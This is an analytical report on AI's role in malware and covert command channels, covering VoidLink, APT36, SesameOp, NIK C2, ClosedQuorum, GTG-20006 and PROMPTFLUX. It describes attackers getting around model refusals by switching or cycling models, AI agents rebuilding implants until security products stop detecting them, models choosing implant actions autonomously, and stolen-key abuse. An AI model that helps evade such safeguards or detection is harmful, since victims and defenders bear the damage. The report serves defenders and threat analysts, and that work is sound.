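The usage examples for the ICMP channel contain two internet addresses. Elastic's researchers took these for real targets and saw them as another sign of real attacks, but in their own list of technical evidence they label both as the operator's. Sysdig and Downing found one of them inside the malware as the address of its C2 server. The examples are therefore at least as likely to show a developer testing on rented machines as a real attack.

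### Known disguises in new code

None of the published analyses of VoidLink describes a new way of hiding traffic. Malware had hidden traffic in pings, DNS look-ups, pictures and web pages for more than a decade before VoidLink. Downing found that VoidLink's disguised web traffic followed patterns familiar from Cobalt Strike. These channels would be variations on known methods under Wendzel and colleagues' test of novelty.

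The ICMP channel also had a weakness like Feederbot's, because its disguise created an oddity. VoidLink discarded the pings that carried its orders without answering them, although the same machine answered ordinary pings. Elastic's researchers pointed out that a monitor that matches pings with replies would detect the missing replies.

Analysts did find unusual features elsewhere in VoidLink. Sysdig called it the first documented malware whose server builds a rootkit on demand for each victim's version of Linux. Elastic's researchers had rarely seen a rootkit that combined two kinds of system code, and they called its way of hiding connections creative. These features hide the malware on the infected computer and could defeat an administrator's checks, but they don't disguise its traffic on the network.

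It is unclear whether the model or the developer thought of them. It is also unclear who chose the channels, because the architecture document that would settle the question is not public. The agent's files included specifications for protocols and message formats, so it probably worked out many details of VoidStream, which is real design work. But the record shows a model implementing and combining known disguises, with no clear case of a model inventing one.

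### Orders in Google Sheets

The evidence that AI wrote the malware is weaker for APT36, a hacking group based in Pakistan, but the evidence of victims is much better. In *APT36*, a March 2026 investigation for the security company Bitdefender, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues found the malware on Indian government and embassy computers. They attributed the attacks to APT36 with medium confidence, partly because a program from the group's earlier campaigns reappeared.

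The attackers produced new variants every day, and most victims had several implants at once. The implants used Slack, Discord, the database services Supabase and Firebase, and Google Sheets for C2 and to send out stolen data. In the Google Sheets version, the operator typed a command into a spreadsheet, and the implant fetched it and wrote the result back. One command contained a typo, which the researchers took as a sign that a person was typing the commands.

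Schipor and colleagues called the evidence of AI assistance conclusive. They found traces of AI-equipped code editors in the project files and emojis in the programs' messages. The editor traces show that the programmer had an AI tool available, but not which lines it wrote. SupaServ, an implant that communicated through Supabase and made its requests look like a web browser's, contained several emojis. The researchers list no comparable sign for the spreadsheet implant, so classifying it as AI-written depends on evidence from the rest of the collection.

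They also explained why a model might be especially good at this type of hidden traffic. Popular services publish instructions and sample code for connecting to them, and models have seen much of this material in training. The explanation is plausible, and it would apply less to a channel in packet timing, for which there is little sample code. But they did not test it by comparing models on both kinds of task.

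The results were uneven. One program could steal passwords from browsers but couldn't send them anywhere, because its server address was still a placeholder. Other programs began to fail once their logic became moderately complex. Schipor and colleagues described the models as rearranging existing patterns, and noted that the spreadsheet channel resembled publicly available tools. Carbanak had used Google Sheets for C2 in 2017, before coding agents existed.

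### Cases with a looser connection

APT27, a hacking group that Google links to China, used Google's Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026). The devices probably formed a relay network, which hides where an attacker's traffic comes from by passing it through rented equipment or equipment that belongs to other people.

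Google runs Gemini and draws on what it observes there, so it was well placed to know that APT27 had used the model. It had to infer the program's purpose from the code, which supported home routers and mobile internet devices and sent traffic through three intermediate devices, whereas an ordinary virtual private network typically uses one. Even if Google is right, the program manages a network that conceals identities, which Cabaj and colleagues classify as anonymisation, not steganography. Google does not say that Gemini designed the network.

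ToxNetV2 is a botnet whose operator consults a language model while running it. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, dated 25 August 2026, explains that infected machines communicate directly with one another instead of depending on one server. The program on the operator's machine sends information about the botnet to a hosted model and turns some of the answers into proposed actions. The operator must approve the more serious ones. The ordinary bots don't use the model.

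The evidence that ToxNetV2 uses AI is strong, because the program contains the model's name and the code that contacts it. This shows AI helping to operate a botnet, but Joe Security, which sells malware analysis software, presents no evidence that a model designed the way the bots communicate.

A ransomware attack in early 2026 used a C2 program, Slopoly, that an AI had probably written. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* attributes the attack to Hive0163, a group that steals data for extortion. Cyber Security News reports that the attackers used Slopoly to keep access to a server for more than a week. The program contained a function called "Jitter", a common term for random variation in timing, but never used it. IBM's analysts called the program "mediocre" and "unspectacular", according to IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware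 actors, IBM says* (2026), though one of them expected this to be temporary.

Some attacks have involved both AI and hidden traffic, with no known connection between the two. SC Media's *Armored Likho APT leverages AI-generated malware and BusySnake Stealer* (2026) summarises Kaspersky's findings about a group that attacked government agencies and electricity companies in Russia, Kazakhstan and Brazil. The group used AI to produce the programs that start an infection. It also had a tunnelling tool, Go2Tunnel, which the summary does not attribute to AI.

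The security company Huntress investigated a break-in of 3 June 2026 in which the attacker used an AI-written script to map the victim's network. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that the attacker then moved the stolen data out through legitimate cloud tools. Although the attacker had AI-written code, the data left by an ordinary route, much as it did in the ShinyHunters cases.

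### How analysts recognise a model's work

The most reliable evidence that a language model helped write malware comes from outside the malware. An AI company may have records of what a suspect asked its model to do, or a developer may leave working files exposed, as VoidLink's developer did. Analysts seldom have either, so they usually look for signs in the code.

In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat research at the security company HUMAN Security. To spot AI-generated malware, Kaye looks for emojis, a comment in the same format on every function, and status messages with uniform wording and good spelling. Human malware authors rarely explain their code so neatly. But the comments are lost when source code is compiled into a program the computer can run. Analysts of a compiled implant have only the status messages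 and the program's structure, and deliberate scrambling can obscure the structure.

Kaye warned that not all code with these features comes from a model. She has long seen placeholder names, for example, in malware whose writers copied sample code from the internet, and a model trained on the same samples may reproduce them. Huntress counted a placeholder server name among its signs of AI authorship, along with excessive colour in the script's output and several backup methods for the same task. A careful or inexperienced human could produce any of these.

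Some mistakes are stronger evidence that a model wrote the code. Google found a criminal group's attack script that exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and the script's comments included a severity score that did not exist. A person would have little reason to invent a score, whereas models often make up plausible details. Downing noticed that VoidLink's start-up messages numbered its phases up to eight, but skipped seven and used five twice. He thought a model had written the parts in response to separate requests. Human programmers also leave gaps in numbering when they delete or move code, so this is weaker evidence.

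Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the Chinese comments in VoidLink's rootkit. Sysdig's researchers took them as evidence of a human expert, because they were technically precise and did not read like machine translation. Elastic's researchers thought they read like a tutorial, which an experienced programmer would not write for such simple code. Both teams quote one of the same comments. Models write fluent Chinese, and VoidLink's AI-written plans were also in Chinese, so the use of Chinese alone is weak evidence of who wrote the comments.

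VoidLink is also a rough test of how well experts recognise AI-written code. Check Point's analysts examined it without knowing its history and attributed it to skilled developers. Sysdig's researchers, who also worked before the leak became public, estimated a 70% to 80% probability that AI had helped. They noticed very regular status messages, the same version number on every component and the stock name "John Doe" in sample data. Downing and Elastic's researchers found further signs, but they published after Check Point had revealed AI's role.

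Check Point's March digest therefore exaggerates when it describes the AI's role as invisible until the leak. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from July, makes the weaker claim that AI involvement is "often invisible" in finished malware. Two independent attempts on one program are too few to show how often analysts would correctly judge AI's role.

The strength of these signs as evidence also depends on how common AI-written malware is. Suppose tidy comments and emojis appear in 60% of malicious scripts written with AI and in 5% of the others. If half of all new malicious scripts are written with AI, 92% of the scripts with these signs will be AI-written. If only one in twenty is, the share drops to 39%. None of these analyses gives the real rates. The March digest advises analysts to assume AI involvement by default. That may be a sensible precaution, but findings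 based on that assumption can't be evidence of how common AI-written malware is.

Comments can also mislead analysts about what a program does. Slopoly's comments called it a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". Polymorphic malware changes its own code to avoid recognition, which Slopoly could not do.

A careful author would remove most of these signs, so analysts are more likely to identify AI-written malware when its author was careless. This may partly explain why so much of it seems mediocre. VoidLink was well made, and Check Point's analysts learned how it was made only because its developer left a folder open.

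## What changes when AI services carry the traffic?

AI helped write VoidLink and APT36's implants, but it had no known role in their traffic afterwards. Other malware contacts AI services while it runs. The malware may receive orders and send replies through the AI company's computers. A model may also choose the implant's next step in place of a human operator. Both are possible even if no model designed the channel, and a service can carry orders without any model running.

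What an AI company can see depends on how the attacker uses its service. An attacker who uses a model to design a hidden channel has to ask for code, and the request may reveal its purpose. If the attacker only passes orders through an account, the orders can be encrypted. If an implant uses a model to make decisions, it has to send a description of the situation that the model can understand.

### Orders left in an OpenAI account

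In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders discovered an implant, which they named SesameOp, while investigating a break-in where the attackers had been present for several months. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), the implant communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another company's service, and this one was for building custom AI assistants. The operator left encrypted orders in an OpenAI account, and the implant collected them, carried them out and posted the encrypted results to the same account.

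OpenAI's review found that the account SesameOp used had made only limited API calls and had not used any models. SesameOp used the account as a dead drop, as Carbanak used Google Sheets in 2017. Microsoft called this use of the API novel, but under Wendzel and colleagues' test it is a variation, because it applies an old idea to a new service. OpenAI planned to retire the API in August 2026, which would close this route but not others like it.

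### An address that looked like a model's

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, found malware whose traffic imitated requests to a language model. Programs often send chat requests to web addresses with the same ending, which OpenAI introduced and other companies copied. The malware used an address with that ending, but it led to the attackers' own program on Tencent's cloud platform. Akamai accepted that a model could in theory be running there, but concluded that the address was camouflage.

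The imitation was shallow. A genuine request normally names a model, contains the conversation so far and includes proof of who the customer is, but the malware's messages had none of these. Akamai compared them with traffic to 151 such addresses among its customers, all of which roughly followed the standard format. The disguise therefore made the malware's traffic unusual, as Feederbot's did.

In its conclusion, Akamai says the attackers hid data in traffic to legitimate AI services, but its own analysis shows the data going to the attackers' server. No AI company handled the messages, so none could have refused them or closed an account. Tencent could have shut down the server, though.

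### Questions sent from a victim's computer

NIK C2, a framework for controlling infected Windows computers, uses a language model. According to Raghuprasad's analysis for Talos, *NIK C2* (2026), the operator writes a request, which the implant sends to OpenAI from the victim's computer. The implant then returns the model's answer to the operator. The operator might, for example, ask the model to analyse data that the implant has just stolen.

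NIK C2 sends orders to the implant through its own control servers, not through OpenAI, and has several fallbacks in case defenders take one down. It also has a backup connection that checks for orders every 250 milliseconds, which would be about 345,600 times in a full day. Its developers seem to have cared more about speed than about hiding the contact.

Talos found a live control server and at least three versions of the implant, and concluded with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is a working tool, not an experiment. Raghuprasad argues that the tool removes the delay between stealing data and exploiting it, which used to give defenders time to react. But an operator could copy the data to another machine and query a model from there. For a small file, such as a list of passwords, NIK C2 would save little time.

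### Models in place of the operator

ClosedQuorum, a Windows implant, uses language models to decide what to do next. It queries up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and counts their answers as votes. It then carries out the action with the most votes, without orders from a person or an attacker-run server. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, describes it as the first publicly documented Windows implant to leave this decision to models.

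The models choose from a fixed list of actions. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) names four of them, including stealing data and making the infection permanent. One of the four had no working code. The implant follows DeepSeek's answer if the models tie, and it waits and tries again if none of them gives a usable answer.

An ordinary script could carry out the same actions in a fixed order. The models might choose a better order, but there is no evidence that they do, because Talos never saw the complete system run. The public version contained placeholders instead of working account keys. Talos linked the developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards, but could not confirm that anyone had used ClosedQuorum in an attack.

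*New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the x47.c botnet, which prompts xAI's Grok to choose from predefined actions that keep the malware on infected computers. The model has more freedom in LAMEHUG, where it writes the commands, and less in ToxNetV2, where the operator must approve the more serious actions.

When a model replaces the operator, the traffic no longer contains the operator's orders, but the malware has to query a model for every decision and still has to send out the data it steals. Talos researchers quoted by Decipher therefore advise defenders to focus on how programs behave instead of blocking addresses. Many legitimate programs contact one AI service, but far fewer contact several and also tamper with other programs or with the passwords Windows stores.

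| Malware | Did an AI service carry orders? | Did a model make decisions? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Yes, in an OpenAI account | No, and no model ran | Microsoft found it in a victim's network |
| Malware found by Akamai | No, it imitated a model's address | No sign of it | Several versions, the oldest from May 2025 |
| NIK C2 | No, it has its own servers | No, the model answers the operator's questions | Talos found a live control server |
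| ClosedQuorum | Models' answers replace orders | Yes, by design | No confirmed use |

Researchers have also relayed orders through AI services in laboratory demonstrations, which show that such channels can work but not that attackers use them.

### Are AI services different from other trusted websites?

As carriers of malware traffic, AI services offer attackers little that older services did not. The FBI's *Update on Government of Iran Cyber Actors' Deployment of Telegram C2* describes malware that Iran's intelligence ministry probably used against dissidents and journalists. The attackers controlled the malware through Telegram, which did not require a language model. They had used it since autumn 2023, about two and a half years before an FBI notice of March 2026.

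One difference is that software, not just people, routinely contacts AI services. A background program that sends a long document to a model may be doing its job, whereas one that uploads a lot of text to a photo-sharing site looks odd. Akamai thinks AI services appeal to attackers partly because defenders increasingly tolerate such traffic. But on many office computers, only a few programs have a reason to contact a model's API directly. Microsoft published a search that lists the programs connecting to OpenAI and counts the computers on which each one does so. An analyst can then check the list for programs that shouldn't be on it.

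The more important difference is that a spreadsheet service can store a customer's text without interpreting it, while a model must process a request to answer it. That gives the AI company a chance to check the request and refuse, so it is hard for an attacker to get a model's help with a message while hiding the message from the company. SesameOp avoided this check because its messages were encrypted and no model ever read them. NIK C2 and ClosedQuorum can't do the same, because the company can understand any request that its model can.

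### What AI companies can see and stop

AI companies' most visible response to misuse is banning accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts used to develop malware, including C2 systems and tools for stealing passwords. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals using information from both inside and outside ChatGPT, including evidence of their work that they had posted in a Telegram channel.

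A ban can disable malware that needs an AI service while it runs, but if a model has already written the malware, the ban only stops further help and can't take back the code. SesameOp's implant contained an API key, a secret string that identifies a program's account to a service. When OpenAI disabled that key, every copy of the implant that used it would have lost its channel at once. ClosedQuorum spreads this risk across several companies, each of which would have to act.

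Disabling a key only helps once somebody notices the misuse. In the SesameOp case, Microsoft's investigators told OpenAI their findings, and OpenAI then identified the account. By then, the attackers had been in the victim's network for months. A provider has little reason to suspect an account that makes a few ordinary API calls and stores encrypted text.

Refusals can work earlier, before any harm is done, but the evidence on how well they work is discouraging. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined attackers' conversations with AI models, using records the attackers had left on computers. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated tricks. One attacker switched to a model without safety restrictions when another model refused. In a different case, a model began to object only after it had built a working tool for flooding websites with traffic.

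These records can't show how often refusals succeed. Talos found them because their owners were careless, and a person who gave up after the first refusal would have left little worth finding. Refusals also seem common enough that malware authors plan for them. VOLTA, a program that steals passwords and other personal data, uses a model to assess how valuable each victim is. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that VOLTA reaches models through an intermediary and, when one refuses, tries another, up to three in total. Working around refusals takes the attacker some effort, but a single company's refusal may not stop the program.

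Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, although it found many on its other models. It says safeguards greatly reduce the ability of Fable and Mythos to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The absence of cases could also mean that attackers had less access to these models, or that Anthropic missed some misuse. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

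### Records and shared intelligence

A provider's records can reveal far more than network traffic. Anthropic could describe attackers' targets, tools, working methods and sometimes nicknames, because the attackers had discussed their operations with Claude or let it run them. An investigator who saw only encrypted connections to Anthropic would have learned almost none of this. OpenAI's records also showed that SesameOp's account had never used a model.

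How much investigators can recover depends on what the AI company keeps and for how long. SesameOp deleted each command from the OpenAI account after collecting it, and the messages were encrypted anyway. Keeping data longer would help some investigations, but it would also preserve the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

Some of the evidence is outside the provider's control, because a program that uses a hosted model usually contains the service's address, a key and the text of its requests. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a free Talos toolkit that searches for these traces in information about suspicious files, without running them. It has up to 24 search filters. Harmless chatbots contain the same basic traces, so the toolkit then looks for signs of malicious behaviour.

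The toolkit found both ClosedQuorum and VOLTA, and Akamai came across its case while searching for malware that used models. Such searches make the growing number of cases hard to interpret. As with CUING's chart of hidden data, the rise could partly reflect more researchers looking.

Sharing information helps because each party sees a different part of an attack. Microsoft, for example, had the implant, while OpenAI had the account. Anthropic says it passed information to authorities and other companies where appropriate, but it does not say how many attacks this prevented. The published cases also do not show how many banned users opened new accounts.

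### Stolen keys and resellers

Account bans rest on the assumption that the account belongs to the attacker, which is false when the attacker uses a stolen API key. Anthropic describes a market in these keys. A thief can sell a key or use it to run a model for free, and the activity appears to come from the key's real owner. Attackers often find keys that customers have accidentally left in public code or mobile apps. The keys in Anthropic's cases came from its customers, not from its own systems.

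Stolen keys can keep working for weeks. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, mentions a separate case in which attackers used $600,000 of AI credits with a key stolen from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

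If the operator doesn't supply an OpenAI key, NIK C2 can use one it finds on the infected computer. The victim then pays for the requests, and OpenAI's records show the victim's key. Talos concluded that nothing in those records identifies the attacker. That may be a little too strong, since the wording of a request could contain clues if OpenAI keeps it. The answers also go back to a control server that investigators can trace. But if OpenAI looked only at the account, it would see a customer making requests from their own computer.

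Banning a customer whose key was stolen would punish the victim. Disabling the key is safer, but it may also break the customer's legitimate software. The customer is often best placed to notice the theft, because they know what their software should be doing and receive the bill.

Resellers make it still harder to know who is using a model. According to Anthropic, fraudulent resellers buy stolen keys from brokers and replace each key when it runs out. The AI company may detect one key after another without learning who the resellers' customers are. Those customers can't be sure what they are getting either. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

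A legitimate intermediary, such as the one VOLTA uses, gives customers access to several companies' models through one account, and it can close that account. The companies that run the models may know less about these customers than about direct customers, so they depend partly on the intermediary's checks.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards don't apply when an attacker runs a model on their own equipment. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer then has no account to ban, no key to disable and no record of the requests, but it can try to make the model less useful to attackers before releasing it.

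*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal roughly doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of what a hacker needs seems to come with general skill at programming and reasoning, which the company did not want to remove.

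The test did not measure skill at designing hidden traffic. That work relies heavily on ordinary network programming, such as message formats and error handling, so removing attack material might affect it even less. People who download a model can also train it further to try to restore what the developer removed.

Downloadable models are easier to use for writing malware than for making an implant's decisions. A person can write malware with one on a private computer, where no provider sees the work. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which means it has about that many weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 3 terabytes, far too much to load unnoticed onto an office computer. The attacker would have to run the model on a server, and the implant would again need to contact an address that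 defenders could block. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, and one of CAIRN's filters already searches for programs that use them this way.

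## Can attackers now change their tools faster than defenders can detect them?

AI can help attackers replace malware soon after a security product detects it, and at least one spying operation has automated most of the work. This is a serious problem for defenders who rely on static signatures, but a smaller one for those whose products detect malware by its behaviour, because a rebuilt program usually has to do the same things as the old one. Nobody has published the timings that would show which side is faster overall.

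### A spying operation that rebuilt its own malware

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for the Russian espionage operation that used Claude to process hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. One operator, a Russian speaker, used the handle "JackPoterz". Anthropic's findings are consistent with public reports that link the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts.

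Their toolkit included two families of Windows implants, a program that stole passwords from browsers, and software for attacking phones. AI agents checked whether security products were detecting any of the malware. When a product did, the agents changed the program and rebuilt it. The operators had designed the agents to repeat this until the product stopped detecting the malware. The new version then went onto disposable servers for victims' computers to download. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' written instructions.

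Spies used to keep a custom tool until defenders learned to recognise it, and then had to build another, so good detection made more work for them. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". More precisely, it claims only that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders develop and deploy them. It also limits the threat to defenders who rely on "static detections alone". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the point about rebuilding tools but omits both qualifications.

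Anthropic does not say how long a rebuild took, how many the agents made or how often they failed. The operators don't seem to have relied on rebuilding alone, because some of their malware also tried to stop victims' computers from receiving security updates, which can include new detection signatures.

### Familiar traffic from new programs

The agents rebuilt implants, but neither Anthropic nor Microsoft (2026), which investigated the same operation, describes them inventing new ways to encode traffic. In the campaign Microsoft investigated, the group tampered with guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar places and sent users to fake software updates that contained malware. The main implant, which Microsoft calls CornFlake, installed itself as a "Cloud Sync Service" and is probably the program that Anthropic lists as CloudSyncSvc.

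Microsoft saw the attackers change CornFlake rapidly. Their control panel could also send a new version to an already infected computer without a second break-in. But they used old disguises. The group's password stealer, for example, made its web requests look like requests for a tracking image and a common type of script. Microsoft published a search for those requests, which would find any rebuilt version that kept the same disguise.

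The attackers may also have used some of the servers for longer than the programs. Microsoft first saw one of the control servers in February 2026 and the two malware files it lists in July, but these dates don't show how long the attackers kept using each one. The control panel could send infected machines a new list of servers, but that is ordinary remote configuration and doesn't require AI.

A new traffic format takes more coordination than a new file, because the implant and the server must both understand it. An agent could probably handle that too, since VoidLink's agent worked from specifications for message formats. Neither company reports that GTG-20006's agents created a new traffic format.

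### PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE

GTG-20006's agents produced finished programs for the operators. Two other malware families were meant to request new code from a model while running on a victim's computer.

In early June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX, a script that asks Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus products won't recognise it. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. But the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the old code, and the script could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. The group classified it as experimental, and Google disabled the assets associated with it.

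The group's November 2025 list contains five malware families that used AI in new ways. Three of them, including LAMEHUG, had appeared in real operations, but the group does not describe any of the three as rewriting itself. The hourly variant of PROMPTFLUX had to copy the same API key and rewriting instructions into every new version. Defenders could look for these fixed parts, and disabling the key would stop further rewrites.

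HONESTCUE, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw in September 2025, uses Gemini to generate the code for its second stage, which downloads and runs another malicious program. The group thinks this design is meant to hinder static analysis and traditional network detection, but reports no test of whether it works. A single user had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, and each differed only slightly from the last. The group therefore suspected that the developer was one person or a small team with modest skills, who had probably not got beyond a proof of concept.

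In February 2026 the group said it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from such experiments. Google Threat Intelligence Group still called AI-aided evasion "often experimental" in May, although it saw a move towards it. (The May account also seems to confuse the two programs, since it describes HONESTCUE in almost the same words that the group had earlier used for PROMPTFLUX.)

By then, attackers were already using a simpler technique: padding malware with irrelevant code, which changes what the file looks like without changing what the malware does. Attackers with suspected links to Russia targeted Ukrainian organisations with two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that a language model had padded this way. LONGSTREAM contained 32 separate checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time, an unusual number.

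By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported that attackers increasingly used frameworks of several autonomous agents. This approach is closer to GTG-20006's than to PROMPTFLUX's. Attackers who run agents on their own side can test a new program before sending it out, whereas malware that rewrites itself on a victim's computer has to produce working code there.

### How much does a faster replacement help?

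A simple model shows why replacement time matters. Suppose that a tool works for D days before defenders detect it, and that the attacker then needs R days to replace it. If this cycle repeats, the attacker has an undetected tool for the following share of the time:

D ÷ (D + R)

If D and R are both 10 days, the share is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. If AI cuts R to one hour, or about 0.04 days, the share rises to 10 ÷ 10.04, or 99.6%. The attacker would then lack an undetected tool for about a day and a half per year instead of six months.

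| Time before detection (D) | Time to replace (R) | Share of time undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days | 50% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 91% |
| 10 days | 1 hour | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 96% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |

These times are invented, because nobody has published real ones for GTG-20006 or any similar operation. Mandiant's dwell times can't be used for D because they measure whole intrusions, not single tools.

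Cutting R from 10 days to one adds 41 percentage points, while cutting it from a day to an hour adds fewer than nine. A skilled team that could already rebuild a tool overnight would therefore gain little from AI in this respect, but a lone attacker who used to need weeks would gain much more.

### When the detector recognises the replacement

The model's result depends on each new tool getting a fresh D days. That is plausible for a static signature, which may match only one version. But behavioural detection may detect the next version as soon as it starts to act.

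Suppose a behavioural detector catches every rebuilt version within one minute, and the attacker still needs an hour for each rebuild. The share of time the tool runs undetected falls from 99.6% to 1 ÷ 61, or 1.6%. If the attacker could also rebuild in a minute, the share would return to 50%, but in one-minute periods that are of little use to a spy. To get back 10 days without detection, the attacker has to change what the tool does. If that redesign takes 10 days, the share is 50% again, and the attacker has gained nothing from faster rebuilding.

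A detector that misses some versions is much less effective. If it instantly catches a proportion p of new versions and the rest last D days, the average undetected time per version is (1 − p) × D, and the share becomes

(1 − p)D ÷ ((1 − p)D + R)

With D at 10 days and R at one hour, a detector that catches 90% of new versions reduces the share only from 99.6% to 96%, because the attacker can quickly retry until one version gets through. A detector that catches 99% reduces the share to 71%, and one that catches 99.9% reduces it to 19%.

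Attackers can also try to avoid behavioural detection. Microsoft found comments in the password stealer's code that referred to specific Microsoft detections, including a behavioural one, and explained how the author had tried to avoid them. Microsoft thought the tidy comments might mean a model had helped write the code. The same account lists several other alerts for the group's methods, such as how its malware survives a restart, gains extra privileges and steals browser passwords. An attacker would have to avoid all of them. But the list doesn't show how many infections the alerts caught, or how many versions they missed.

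### Twelve samples on customers' computers

The most direct evidence that behavioural detection still works comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells such detection. The team collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, ranging from ransomware controlled by a model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its file name. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products raised alerts for all 12. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs.

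Several of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think its developers wrote partly with a language model. Unit 42 counts seven versions compiled in six days, though its list of files contains eight. The company's products classified them all as malware, so rapid rebuilding did not help FunkSec against those products. This isn't a full test of the language model, though, because nobody knows whether the developers made the new versions in response to detections.

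The results also come from a small and rather old sample. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, six months before the earliest activity in Anthropic's report. The 12 files belong to only five families, and some had no known AI component beyond the branding used to trick victims. Unit 42 also started from samples that somebody had already identified, so the sample could not include malware that nobody had noticed.

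Even if the 12 were independent tests, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. At that rate, an attacker in the model who rebuilt in an hour would still be undetected 98% of the time. Unit 42's result is encouraging for the malware of early 2025, but it can't show that the same products would stop an attacker who keeps rebuilding until none of them detects the malware.

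### What the model leaves out

In the model, the only consequence of detection is the time the attacker spends replacing the tool. In practice, an alert may also lead investigators to the rest of the intrusion. Faster replacement keeps the attacker hidden for more of the time, but it increases this risk because defenders detect more tools. With D at 10 days, they would detect about 18 tools a year if each replacement took 10 days, and about 36 if it took an hour. If each detection had a 5% chance of exposing the whole operation, the operation's chance of lasting the year would fall from 40% to 16%.

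It also assumes that the attacker learns of each detection at once. If the attacker finds out three days later, the one-hour rebuild gives a share of 77%, not 99.6%. GTG-20006 used its agents to shorten this delay. Defenders can lengthen it by quietly watching an intruder before they block anything, but the intruder may keep stealing in the meantime.

Another assumption is that D stays the same from one version to the next. Defenders who have studied one version may recognise its successors sooner. If the first version went undetected for 10 days and each later version for half as long as the one before, the total undetected time would never exceed 20 days, however many versions the attacker made. An agent that made deeper changes each time might avoid this decline, but it would also have more chances to break something.

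If half of all rebuilds failed, the average replacement would take two hours instead of one, and the share would fall only to 99.2%. A faulty version that reached victims would hurt the operator more, because it could crash and draw attention, or cut off the operator's access to the infected machine.

A high share helps some attackers more than others. Thieves as fast as the ShinyHunters affiliates may finish before anyone detects their first tool, so R hardly matters to them. Spies who want to stay for months gain the most from replacing their tools quickly.

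### Who pays for each new detection?

Another invented example shows what it would mean for AI to invert the cost, as Anthropic claims. If a new signature costs a security company $400 of an analyst's time and forces an attacker to spend $4,000 on a programmer to rebuild the tool, each dollar of defence costs the attacker $10. If an AI agent can do the rebuild for $40, each dollar of defence costs the attacker only 10 cents.

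A security company writes a signature once and sends it to all its customers, so the cost per customer may be tiny, while the attacker has to get each new version onto every infected machine that matters. A single signature can also match more than one version, and a good one may still work after several rebuilds. According to *February 2nd, 2026* (2026), a set of Google product notes, Google staff released rules for six newly tracked malware families in one week and updated the rules for ten others. The rules are written in YARA, a format for describing patterns found in malicious files. The notes don't include how long each family had been active, so they show how much the staff produced but not how quickly they reacted.

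Attackers could already make altered copies of their malware automatically before language models existed. GTG-20006's control panel had ordinary options to scramble the code of each new build. An agent can also find the part that a security product flagged and change that part. This probably saves the most work when simple scrambling has failed, which is when an attacker would once have needed an expert.

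Behavioural detection takes more work to develop than static signatures, because engineers have to limit false alarms about legitimate programs. Once it works, though, the attacker may have to redesign the tool instead of rebuilding it. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for products that depend on static signatures, which is how Anthropic worded it. It doesn't show that defenders in general now put more work into each new detection than attackers put into evading it.

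### If both sides automate

The advantage depends on whether AI speeds up attackers' replacement of detected tools more than it speeds up defenders' detection of new ones. If it sped up both by the same factor, neither side would gain. An attacker whose tools each last 10 days before detection and take 10 days to replace has an undetected tool half the time, and that would still be true if both times fell to an hour.

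Attackers can probably change their tools faster than defenders can update static signatures. An attacker can test a new program in private, rebuild it if it fails, and release it only when it passes. Defenders usually can't begin until somebody has obtained a copy, and then they have to check that the new signature doesn't match harmless software and get it onto customers' machines. They can automate the analysis, but they still have to be careful with the release, because a bad signature can block a program that thousands of people need.

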